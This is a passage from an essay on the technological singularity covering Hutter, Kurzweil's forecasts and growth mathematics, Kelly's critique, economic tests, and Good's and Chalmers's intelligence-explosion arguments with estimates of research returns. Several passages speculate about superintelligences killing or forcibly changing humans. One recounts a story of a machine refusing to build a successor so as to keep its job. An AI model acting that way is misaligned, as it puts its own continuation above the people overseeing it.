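The simplicity barrier concerns assumptions that might no longer hold once greater minds exist. According to this argument, most of what people take for granted depends on evolution, everyday physics or the strategies of competing individuals. For instance, jealousy exists because humans evolved to compete for mates, and a mind designed from scratch need not have it. If superintelligences replaced evolution with design, lived in simulations with different physics and had no rivals, forecasts that relied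 on any of these assumptions would all fail.

This is a serious objection to Hutter's argument from competition, which assumes rivals and scarcity. It is a weaker objection to Nielsen's limits, because a simulated world still has to run on a physical computer. A resident might seem to fly faster than light, but the computer could not send a signal faster than light.

### Watching it happen and living through it

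Whether someone can understand life beyond the threshold may also depend on which side of it they are on. Hutter compares outsiders, who are ordinary biological humans, with insiders, who are intelligent programs living in a simulated world.

In his first scenario, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, and the insiders think and act faster and faster. For a while the outsiders can record events and play them back slowly, but they soon fall behind. If the insiders live through a thousand years in each outside year, an outsider watching the recording at normal speed will be 999 years behind after the first year. Eventually the recording equipment can't keep up either.

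Hutter also uses information theory to explain why the recordings might become meaningless. Compression removes the patterns in a message, so a perfectly compressed message has none left, and nobody without the key can distinguish it from random noise. An advanced society would have good reasons to compress its information, so outsiders might be able to measure general physical properties, such as the computers' heat output, without realising that they were watching a society.

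In the other scenario, computers of fixed efficiency spread over more and more matter. Outsiders could know what was coming without understanding the insiders, because the two groups would compete for resources and the outsiders would probably lose. Hutter thinks that the outsiders might flee for a time, but that the expansion would eventually overtake them.

Life might feel quite ordinary to the insiders. If a computer speeds up the insiders and their surroundings equally, they notice nothing unless they look outside, where everything seems to slow down. They have new inventions, fashions and arts, and progress seems to go at a normal pace. If the computer's speed rises hyperbolically, as in the simple pole, an endless future for them could fit into a finite time outside. Hutter notes that this reverses the usual account of a black hole, in which the traveller reaches the centre in a finite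 time by her own clock, while a distant observer never sees her cross the edge.

But human life could feel ordinary without having continued in its present form. Hutter's insiders may remember being human, but they live in software, and he expects that copying or modifying them would be easy. He thinks this would make individual lives much less valuable.

On the mailing list, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He still preferred "singularity" because a horizon suggests that the same traveller keeps moving toward it. He wrote that one could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the description seems wrong.

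### Can the unknowable be good?

Someone who accepts the strong claim, that nothing can be known about life beyond the threshold, can't consistently say that such life will be good, bad or posthuman. Even the threshold sense of "singularity" conflicts with this claim, because it implies that nobody beyond the threshold lives a human life in its present form.

The strong claim that nothing can be known about life beyond the singularity also makes preparation pointless. Bostrom observed that if nobody could foresee any of the consequences, nobody would have a reason to try to bring the singularity about in one way rather than another. A cautious person could still prefer the world we know to a completely unknown one, but could not argue that the unknown one would be worse.

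Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 discussion shows how hard it is to keep to the strong claim. He insisted that human civilisation would not survive superintelligence and that asking what life would be like afterwards made no sense, yet he also said that the singularity was a good thing. He reasoned that if moral questions have true answers, more intelligent minds should be better at finding them and more likely to act on them. He admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was not like that. Vinge felt drawn to this vision, but he warned that many successful ideologies had promised something both good and inevitable.

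Yudkowsky partly retreated in *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*. He wrote that he had called superintelligences ethical without any idea what "ethical" meant, and that the ultimate good might involve taking humanity apart for its atoms. He now had no idea what superintelligences would want, but he could say which facts about them would matter most to humans: whether they needed more matter or energy, whether they valued humans, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, everyone would die. If they valued humans and did not force anyone to change, people could remain human for as long as they liked.

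That seems about as far as prediction can go when goals are unknown. The conditional statements may be right even though nobody knows which condition will hold. They also show people what they can work on, since anyone who can influence a greater mind's goals can influence the result. In practice, Vinge came close to this position. He liked to speculate about life beyond the threshold, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so, and he told Hanson that in a soft takeoff such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

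### Unforeseeable futures and the end of human life

Human life in its present form could end in a way that people had foreseen. In 1998 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he thought it hard to see why anyone would build one. Anyone who knew its goal and abilities could predict that it would make a great many benches and leave no people alive, though nobody could predict how it would do this or overcome resistance. In *why do people think humans are stupid*, an online discussion begun by DragonGod, a commenter argued similarly that if AI becomes powerful enough to destroy us, it hardly matters whether its thoughts are of a kind we could never have or are just faster and more numerous than ours.

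Human life could also go on while greater minds remained a complete mystery. Nielsen doubted that superintelligent machines would necessarily want to dominate the parts of life that people care about. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth because they mostly need different things. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange information faster. People on Earth would not know what was happening there and could go on living as before. He worried only that some less capable superhumans might stay behind.

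## How does the threshold differ from Kurzweil's accelerating returns?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and computer scientist, thinks people can foresee the singularity well enough to date it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described it as a future period when technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". This is close to the threshold sense of the word, but most of his argument concerns the speed of change. He attributes that speed to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each stage of technology supplies better tools for the next, so progress is exponential or faster.

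Kurzweil's accelerating returns are at most a possible cause of the threshold. Kurzweil quotes Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and reads exponential progress into it, but Ulam wrote only that progress was "ever accelerating", and progress can accelerate without being exponential. The point of Ulam's sentence was that human affairs could not continue in their present form.

### Two feedback loops

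Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) describes two feedback loops. In one, engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. In the other, people spend more on computing as it becomes cheaper and more useful, so the growth rate increases. No single method can improve forever, but he expects engineers to switch to a new method whenever they reach the limits of an old one.

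Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 machines of the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to computers with integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He therefore saw Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth stage of a longer trend. He expected computing to keep growing after Moore's law ended, which he thought would happen by 2019.

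Some independent evidence supports this. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a newsletter essay, cites two researchers' estimates of the total computing capacity of the world's machines. The estimates end in 2007. Capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007, so the doubling time fell from about sixteen months to twelve. The total rises when people buy more computers as well as when computers improve, so the figures reflect both of Kurzweil's loops.

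Kurzweil made a much bolder claim about progress in general. He thought its rate was doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000 years. Kurzweil's figure results from counting each whole decade at the rate reached only at its end. The same shortcut gives the 100 years of progress he expected in 25 years, while smooth doubling gives 67.

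That is a small error for this kind of forecast. The lack of an agreed unit of progress is a bigger problem. Anyone can check how many calculations a dollar buys, but a count of great innovations depends on who makes the list.

### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil expects that by 2029 a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text alone. He expects the singularity around 2045. In his exchange with More, he explained that passing the test "will not immediately alter human identity" deeply enough to count as the singularity, so even he does not treat human-level AI as the threshold yet (More and Kurzweil).

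AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the hardware calculation behind the later date. Kurzweil puts the human brain at 10^16 calculations a second and all of humanity, counted as ten billion people, at 10^26. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, each year's new machines can do 10^35 calculations a second, which is a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

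AI Impacts questions why Kurzweil set the threshold at a billion times all human intelligence. By his figures, the machines built each year would match all human brains combined in the early 2030s, and he did not explain why that would be too little to transform human life.

The choice of ratio matters less to the date than one might expect. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, has a formula for the number of calculations a second, S, that $1,000 buys:

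S = 10^(6 × 3.4^x − 11)

Here x is the number of centuries since 1900. With spending fixed at a trillion dollars a year, new machines reach a million times human capacity in about 2042, a billion times in 2049 and a trillion times in 2055. The billionfold date is therefore about four years later than the one in the main text. If the curve holds, 2045 is a reasonable middle guess. But the calculation gives no reason to think people's lives would change at any of these ratios.

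In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates but describes the event differently. The singularity is now the point at which people merge with AI by connecting their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, which would expand their minds millions of times. He stresses that the word is a metaphor and that no rate of change will become infinite.

Kurzweil's merger is a better threshold because it involves a change in human beings. It also requires more than cheap chips. According to Letters from Prometheus, the merger needs a brain interface with between a few million and a few tens of millions of channels. Surgeons would have to be able to install it safely, and people would have to want it. Computing could reach his 2045 figure without any change to people's brains. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil still lives in utopia* notes that many other futurists place the singularity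 at the moment when AI can direct its own growth, which would not require a brain interface.

Kurzweil has at least made forecasts that people can check. Letters from Prometheus reports two reviews by LessWrong volunteers of predictions he made in 1999. Of 172 claims about 2009, they judged 42 per cent true and 46 per cent false, and found the rest too vague. Of 105 claims about 2019, they judged 24 per cent true and 67 per cent false. Many of the claims that failed for 2009 had come true by 2020. He seems to be better at predicting what will happen than when, which is a weakness in a theory that mainly predicts a date.

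### When does growth become infinite?

In 1999, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out the conditions under which growth in computing would produce a mathematical singularity. They assumed that the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, grows at a rate proportional to the power of those computers, V, so that dW/dt = V in suitable units. Whether a singularity occurs then depends on how V varies with W.

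Kurzweil assumed that power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W), with V = W. Then dW/dt = W, so W = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth and remains finite at all times.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, thought this was too pessimistic because innovations multiply one another. If one discovery halves the work needed to sort a list and another doubles the speed of a chip, together they make sorting four times as fast. Ten such discoveries give a factor of 1,024. Computing power V then grows exponentially with knowledge W, so V = e^W. Solving dW/dt = e^W gives W = −ln(T − t), and therefore V = 1/(T − t). This is the simple pole again, with computing power becoming infinite at date T.

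He soon decided that e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. But a much weaker assumption also produces a singularity. If the power of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, total power is V = W², and dW/dt = W² has the solution W = 1/(T − t).

There is a general test for whether such an equation reaches infinity. If knowledge grows at the rate dW/dt = f(W), then gaining a small amount dW takes a time dW/f(W). The total time from a starting level W₀ to infinity is the sum of all these steps:

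T = ∫ dW/f(W), taken from W₀ to infinity

W becomes infinite on a finite date exactly when the integral converges to a finite number. For f(W) = W, the integral is the logarithm of W, which grows without limit, so there is no singularity. For f(W) = W², the integral is 1/W₀, which is finite, so there is a singularity.

For an intermediate case such as f(W) = W ln W, the integral is ln(ln W). It also grows without limit, but so slowly that it reaches only about 5.4 when W is 10^100. The solution is a double exponential, W = exp(e^t), in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If the logarithm is squared, the integral converges and W again has a singularity at a finite time.

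| Growth of knowledge, dW/dt | Solution | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| W | e^t | never |
| W ln W | exp(e^t) | never |
| W (ln W)² | exp(1/(1 − t)) | 1 |
| W^1.01 | (100/(100 − t))^100 | 100 |
| W² | 1/(1 − t) | 1 |
| e^W | −ln(1 − t) | 1 |

(The two rows with logarithms start from W = e, about 2.7, the last row from W = 0, and the others from W = 1.)

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that any exponent above 1 produces a singularity. Lowering the exponent towards 1 only postpones the date. A quantity that starts by growing at 3 per cent a year becomes infinite after about 33 years with an exponent of 2, and after about 3,300 years with an exponent of 1.01.

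Nobody could distinguish an exponent of 1.01 from an exponent of 1 using past data. With an exponent of 1.01, a quantity growing at 3 per cent would still be growing at only 3.2 per cent after it had increased a thousandfold. Yet the two histories, though almost identical, differ in that only the one with the higher exponent reaches infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil drew a similar conclusion from the exchange, writing that the difference between a singularity that is a "wall" and one that is a "surge" comes from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

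In Moravec's equations, computing power V grows with knowledge W as V = e^W. If people working at a steady pace do all the research, then dW/dt = 1 and V = e^t, an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do the research, the same relation gives a singularity. Extrapolating from a century of exponential growth can therefore mislead, because a singularity could still follow if computers take over the research. The question of who does the research has more to do with Good's intelligence explosion than with the shape of Kurzweil's curve.

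Moravec's equations were discussed on the Extropians' mailing list in 1999, in the thread *Re: Hans Moravec*. Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating so many computers. If each discovery becomes harder as knowledge (W) accumulates, so that progress is V/W^b instead of simply computing power (V), then with V = W² we get dW/dt = W^(2 − b), which has a singularity only if b is less than 1. Another contributor complained that people doing such exercises were trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. That seems right, because the equations show which assumptions produce a singularity, but economists would have to measure b to find out whether those assumptions hold.

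Kurzweil doesn't expect knowledge to become infinite. In his appendix, he finds that hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thinks the record fits a double exponential instead.

### The double exponential that wasn't

The formula Kurzweil published in 2002 is not a double exponential. He added his second feedback loop, exponentially growing spending, to the case V = W. Leaving out some constants, this gives:

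dW/dt = e^(gt) × W

Here g is the growth rate of spending. He gave the solution as V = A × (B^(Ct))^(Dt), where A, B, C and D are constants. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this is just A × B^(CDt²), or A × e^(ct²) for a suitable constant c. Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential is multiplied by the same factor every year. If the rate is 10 per cent now and 20 per cent in a decade, the published formula gives 30 per cent after two decades and 40 per cent after three, while a double exponential gives 40 and 80 per cent.

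The equation does yield what he wanted, but the solution was mistaken. Dividing by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is e^(gt). Integrating gives ln W = e^(gt)/g plus a constant, so W is a double exponential. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution.

The appendix also contains a smaller error. It derives a double exponential in another way, by supposing that knowledge, W, grows like the value of a network, at the rate W + W ln W. It gives the solution as exp(e^t), but that function solves dW/dt = W ln W. Moravec had found the correct solution, exp(e^t − 1), two years earlier. This is also a double exponential, so the error doesn't change the conclusion.

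Exponential and double exponential trends never become infinite, so Kurzweil's theory does not predict a singularity in the mathematical sense. In remarks published by the Washington Monthly, he accepts that such trends only reach "fantastic levels eventually".

### A brain for a thousand dollars

Kurzweil's formula predicts that in about 2023, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate for one human brain. That prediction is now easy to check.

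In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5080, at $999. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces RTX 5090 for $1,999, 5070 for $549*, it does 56.3 trillion calculations a second with 32-bit numbers, less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil had forecast for 2023. Nvidia advertises 1,801 trillion for AI work, which uses much less precise numbers, but even that is less than a fifth of his forecast. Letters from Prometheus found a similar gap in the data Kurzweil collected for his 2024 book, where the best machine of 2023 was about two orders of magnitude below the forecast.

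The fair figure depends on how precise the brain's calculations are, which nobody knows. But the growth rates are evidence against the forecast whichever figure is used.

| Computing power per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's data, 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| Kurzweil's data, 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| Kurzweil's estimate in 2001 | 1 year |
| Kurzweil's formula for 2023 | 11 months |
| Kurzweil's estimate in 2024 | 16 months |
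| Epoch AI, graphics processors | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, processors for machine learning | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips bought 2023–2025 | 21 months |

The rows for graphics and machine-learning processors come from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*. The last row converts the growth rate in Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which is 49 per cent a year with a range of 36 to 66 per cent. This growth is still extraordinary, and Kurzweil was right that it would outlast many predictions of its end. But his second exponential, the claim that the doublings would keep getting closer together, has failed. His formula predicted a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, while his 2024 book reports a gain of about 11,200 times since 2005.

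$1,000 will buy 10^16 full-precision calculations a second in about 2035 if the number it buys doubles every sixteen months, or in about 2043 if it doubles every two and a half years.

The missed forecast matters less for the date of human-level AI than it might seem, because an AI laboratory can spend far more than $1,000. About 180 of those graphics cards, costing about $180,000, would do 10^16 full-precision calculations a second, and large companies own much more hardware than that. Chip prices fell more slowly than Kurzweil predicted, but his other feedback loop has made up for this, as investors put large sums into chips.

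Software also developed in a way Kurzweil hadn't emphasised. In 2002 he expected scientists to have reverse-engineered the human brain by 2029, in enough detail to recreate its abilities. AI Impacts pointed out that his argument about software never measured in years how its progress compared with that of hardware. Researchers have since built very capable systems by training large neural networks, without first understanding the brain. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits this to cheap computing, noting that computing per dollar improved about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016. He may therefore be nearly right about 2029 even though the two trends he relied on most, ever-faster doublings and brain science, fell short of his expectations.

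### No special point on the curve

Even if the curve had held perfectly, it would not contain a threshold. Kevin Kelly made this objection in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium.

An exponential curve looks the same from every point on it. If something has been doubling every ten years for a very long time, then in any year, seven-eighths of its growth has happened in the previous thirty years. A graph scaled so that today's value reaches the top of the page is nearly flat for most of history and shoots up just before the present. A graph drawn the same way a century ago, or a century from now, would look identical. Kelly called the singularity a mirage that moves along with us. He imagined Benjamin Franklin making the chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was happening then.

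Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was approaching the "knee of the curve", and in his 2024 book he places readers in the "sharply steepening part". But where the curve seems to bend depends only on the scale of the chart.

Kelly also criticized a chart on which Kurzweil had plotted the major events of biological and technological history. Both axes are logarithmic and time is measured back from the present, so the line heads toward whatever date the chart was drawn. The blogger Kevin Drum extended it by thirty years and found that the singularity should already have happened.

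In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) rightly objected that nobody can validly extend such a line, and that he had meant the chart only as evidence that change had sped up in the past. He conceded the main point, that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argued that its effects become explosive once growth reaches "transformative levels". For example, only a few thousand scientists noticed when the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, but everybody noticed when it grew from 10 million to 80 million, although the curve had the same shape.

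This is a good answer, and it changes the argument. The internet mattered when it reached most people's offices and homes, so the special point comes from the number of people in the world.

A parable in Kurzweil's 2005 book shows this more clearly. Lily pads on a lake double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 per cent of the water and goes on holiday. When he comes back a few weeks later, the pads have doubled seven times, covered the lake and killed his fish. Kurzweil tells the story to show how deceptive exponential growth is, but the pads grow no differently on the day the fish die. That day is fatal because of the size of the lake, since the same pads would have been harmless on a bigger one.

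A forecaster who wants to find a threshold has to specify the level at which human life could no longer continue in its present form. It might be when machines can do any job for less than it costs a person to live, or when medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year. Any kind of growth, including linear growth, could reach such a level. Kurzweil proposes the point at which $1,000 buys the computing power of a human brain, but this is a weak candidate because we can infer little about how people live from the price of computing power.

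Kelly also thought people would not notice a great transition while they were in it. He tells a story in which a caveman by a fire announces that they are all talking, and the others have no idea what he means. In 2026 a reader suggested to him that the singularity had never really been about rates, and that a phase transition can reorganise everything even when the underlying change is smooth. Kelly agreed and admitted he had mixed up the two ideas. He added that a phase transition could come "any day now", long before the kind of singularity that exponential charts seem to imply.

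*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a tongue-in-cheek essay of February 2026, fitted a curve with a pole, a point where it becomes infinite, to five measures of AI: scores on a general-knowledge test, the amount of text a dollar buys, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" abilities. Only the number of papers curved toward a definite date, in 2034. The essay concluded that machines are improving steadily while people's excitement about them is accelerating.

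It is a good joke, but the other measures could hardly have behaved differently. Test scores and shares of code can't exceed 100 per cent, and the share of code had only two data points. The author also took logarithms of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential growth.

### Is the whole economy speeding up?

Economic output is a broader test, because it counts technology only when people put it to use. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Robin Hanson noted that computing power had doubled every two years for half a century, while consumption per person had doubled only about every 35 years. He asked what it would take for the economy to grow as fast as computers.

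How much a fast-growing sector raises overall growth depends partly on its share of the economy. If one sector makes up 5 per cent of the economy and grows by 50 per cent a year while everything else grows by 2 per cent, the whole economy grows by 4.4 per cent. If the fast sector's share rises to half, the total grows by 26 per cent. But fast growth also makes a product cheaper, and if people then spend a smaller part of their income on it, the sector's share falls and so does its effect on overall growth. Even a millionfold increase in computing therefore does little for growth if people mainly want more housing and nursing care.

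The economist William Nordhaus devised tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Growth should explode only if information technology can readily substitute for everything else, either in what people buy or in how firms produce it. In that case, its share of spending, or capital's share of income, should be rising quickly. Most of his tests gave evidence against a near singularity. A few trends, such as capital's growing share of income, were consistent with one, but they were so slow that he put it many decades away. His data predate the recent AI boom, which could make machines far better substitutes for workers than earlier computers were.

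Economists also disagree about the shape of growth over the very long run. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few successive exponentials. Output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years under industry. Each change of mode multiplied the growth rate by roughly 60 to 250. Another change of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

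Hanson called the suggestion weak, recognising that two transitions are very few to extrapolate from. His model fits the last century and a half well because growth in the richest countries has been very steady. It also implies that a jump in growth need not end human life in its present form, since people still aged, died and ran the world after both earlier jumps.

David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, took the opposite view of the same history in 2020. He fitted estimates of world output since 10,000 BC with a single process in which a bigger economy grows faster in percentage terms, and he added random shocks to represent wars, plagues and lucky inventions. The model fit the data well and projected that output would become infinite, with a median year of 2047. Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the human system is unstable and could as easily collapse as take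 off, not as a literal forecast.

That date is strikingly close to Kurzweil's, but the evidence behind it is weaker than the agreement suggests. Economists have no measurements of world output in 5000 BC. They estimate it mostly from population, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. A hyperbolic curve for early output is therefore largely the hyperbolic population curve of 1960 in another form, and that curve stopped fitting population growth when families got smaller.

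Recent figures don't follow Roodman's curve either. If output followed a curve with a simple pole at 2047, it would be growing by nearly 5 per cent a year in 2026 and by 10 per cent in 2037. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s but by about 3 per cent in the mid-2020s. According to Letters from Prometheus, American productivity growth has slowed since its peak in the 1960s, apart from the recovery that began in the mid-1990s. It picked up again in 2024 and 2025, to more than 2 per cent a year, but that is well within the range of the past century.

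AI may raise productivity growth. Letters from Prometheus quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will add a total of 16 to 33 per cent to productivity over ten or twenty years, and a McKinsey estimate that productivity could grow by as much as 4 per cent a year. At 4 per cent, output per hour doubles in about 18 years. US productivity growth last approached that rate in the 1960s, and people then did not see it as the end of human life in its present form.

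## How does the threshold differ from an intelligence explosion?

Kurzweil's curves describe how fast technology improves, whoever does the improving. The British statistician I. J. Good thought the pace would change completely once machines did the improving. A machine better than people at designing machines could build an even better one, and so on, in a runaway process he called an "intelligence explosion". Such an explosion is only one possible cause of the threshold, though many writers now call the explosion itself the "singularity".

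### The last invention

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. There would then "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote the passage often leave out.

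Almost everything before the word "unquestionably" follows from the definition, but the explosion does not, because the improvement from each machine to the next might keep shrinking.

Good also explained why anyone would build a machine more intelligent than a person. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that a machine as intelligent as a man would be pointless, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought that anyone who could build it could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. He suggested this machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

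Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might do enormous harm. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an earlier version of his argument, he expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, so that people would no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but also that the machine might make humanity redundant. He thought it would probably arrive before 2000 and "transform society in an unimaginable way", according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Good expected something like the threshold, but he argued for the intelligence explosion and said little about why human life would change so much afterwards.

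### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's paragraph as an argument that opponents could attack one step at a time. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

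1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. An explosion in his sense could therefore last longer than a working life.

He gave two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy what it does. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

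The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce a genius. Copying a brain more accurately wouldn't produce greater intelligence either, because even a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be different, since programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

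For the third premise he needed what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said.

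Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubted that they would set in so early. He argued that Alan Turing was not enormously more intelligent than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing of importance. The example shows that a small difference in ability can have a large effect once, but not that the effect would keep recurring, because Turing did not design a mind more capable than his own.

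Every premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they already have, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban or simple unwillingness. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not impose one because they feared a foreign power would develop the technology first. Machines might also be unwilling, as in a science-fiction story Good mentioned, in which a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could keep its job and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition".

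People who reject the idea that intelligence is a single thing can still accept much of this argument. It requires only some ability that, as it improves, makes it easier to produce more of the same ability. Chalmers suggested programming. But an explosion in programming would matter to most people only if other abilities, such as doing science or winning a war, rose with it.

Chalmers also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think ever faster without thinking any better. Either could happen alone, though each would strengthen the other.

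### When would improvement run away?

Economists have an equation for research that turns the proportionality thesis into something people can measure:

dA/dt = A^p × R^q

Here A is the quality of AI software, such as how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and R is research effort. The exponent q measures how much extra effort helps, and it is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent p measures how past progress affects further progress. If p is below 1, each doubling of A takes more research than the last, because people have already found the easier ideas.

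If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes dA/dt = A^(p + q), apart from a constant factor, and growth explodes when p + q is above 1, as in Moravec's equations.

Researchers usually express the condition in terms of r = q/(1 − p). When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. If p is below 1, r is above 1 exactly when p + q is above 1. In that case, each doubling of research improves software more than enough to bring about the next doubling.

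The table compares values of r above and below 1, taking p as 0 for simplicity and assuming the first doubling of software quality takes a year.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 21 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 42 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

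With r at 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after less than eight years. Physical limits would stop the process first, by pushing r below 1. With r at 0.8 there is no explosion, but software still becomes a thousand times better in twenty years. People living through those twenty years might not care much whether r was above or below 1.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates fall between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1.

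Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated what the central estimates would imply. With average values of 1.40 for q and 1.01 for 1 − p, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

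The evidence for these numbers is weak. Ho and Whitfill themselves blame much of the disagreement among experts on flawed data and models. They measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. Chan and colleagues add that computing power was growing rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from bigger computers. If so, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

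A deeper problem is that r is based on treating research effort as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

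An intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. By Tadepalli's formula, automating half of all research tasks can speed research up by at most about six times, however many machines are available, while automating nine-tenths raises the limit to about 370 times. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, with less computing for each.

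Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations. The outcome is this uncertain mostly because published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ about tenfold. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

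### Chips and waiting

Tadepalli's model covers only the computing that AI researchers run on, not the computing they need for experiments. If a laboratory's chips can support a thousand experiments a month, a hundredfold increase in researchers helps it choose better experiments but not run more of them.

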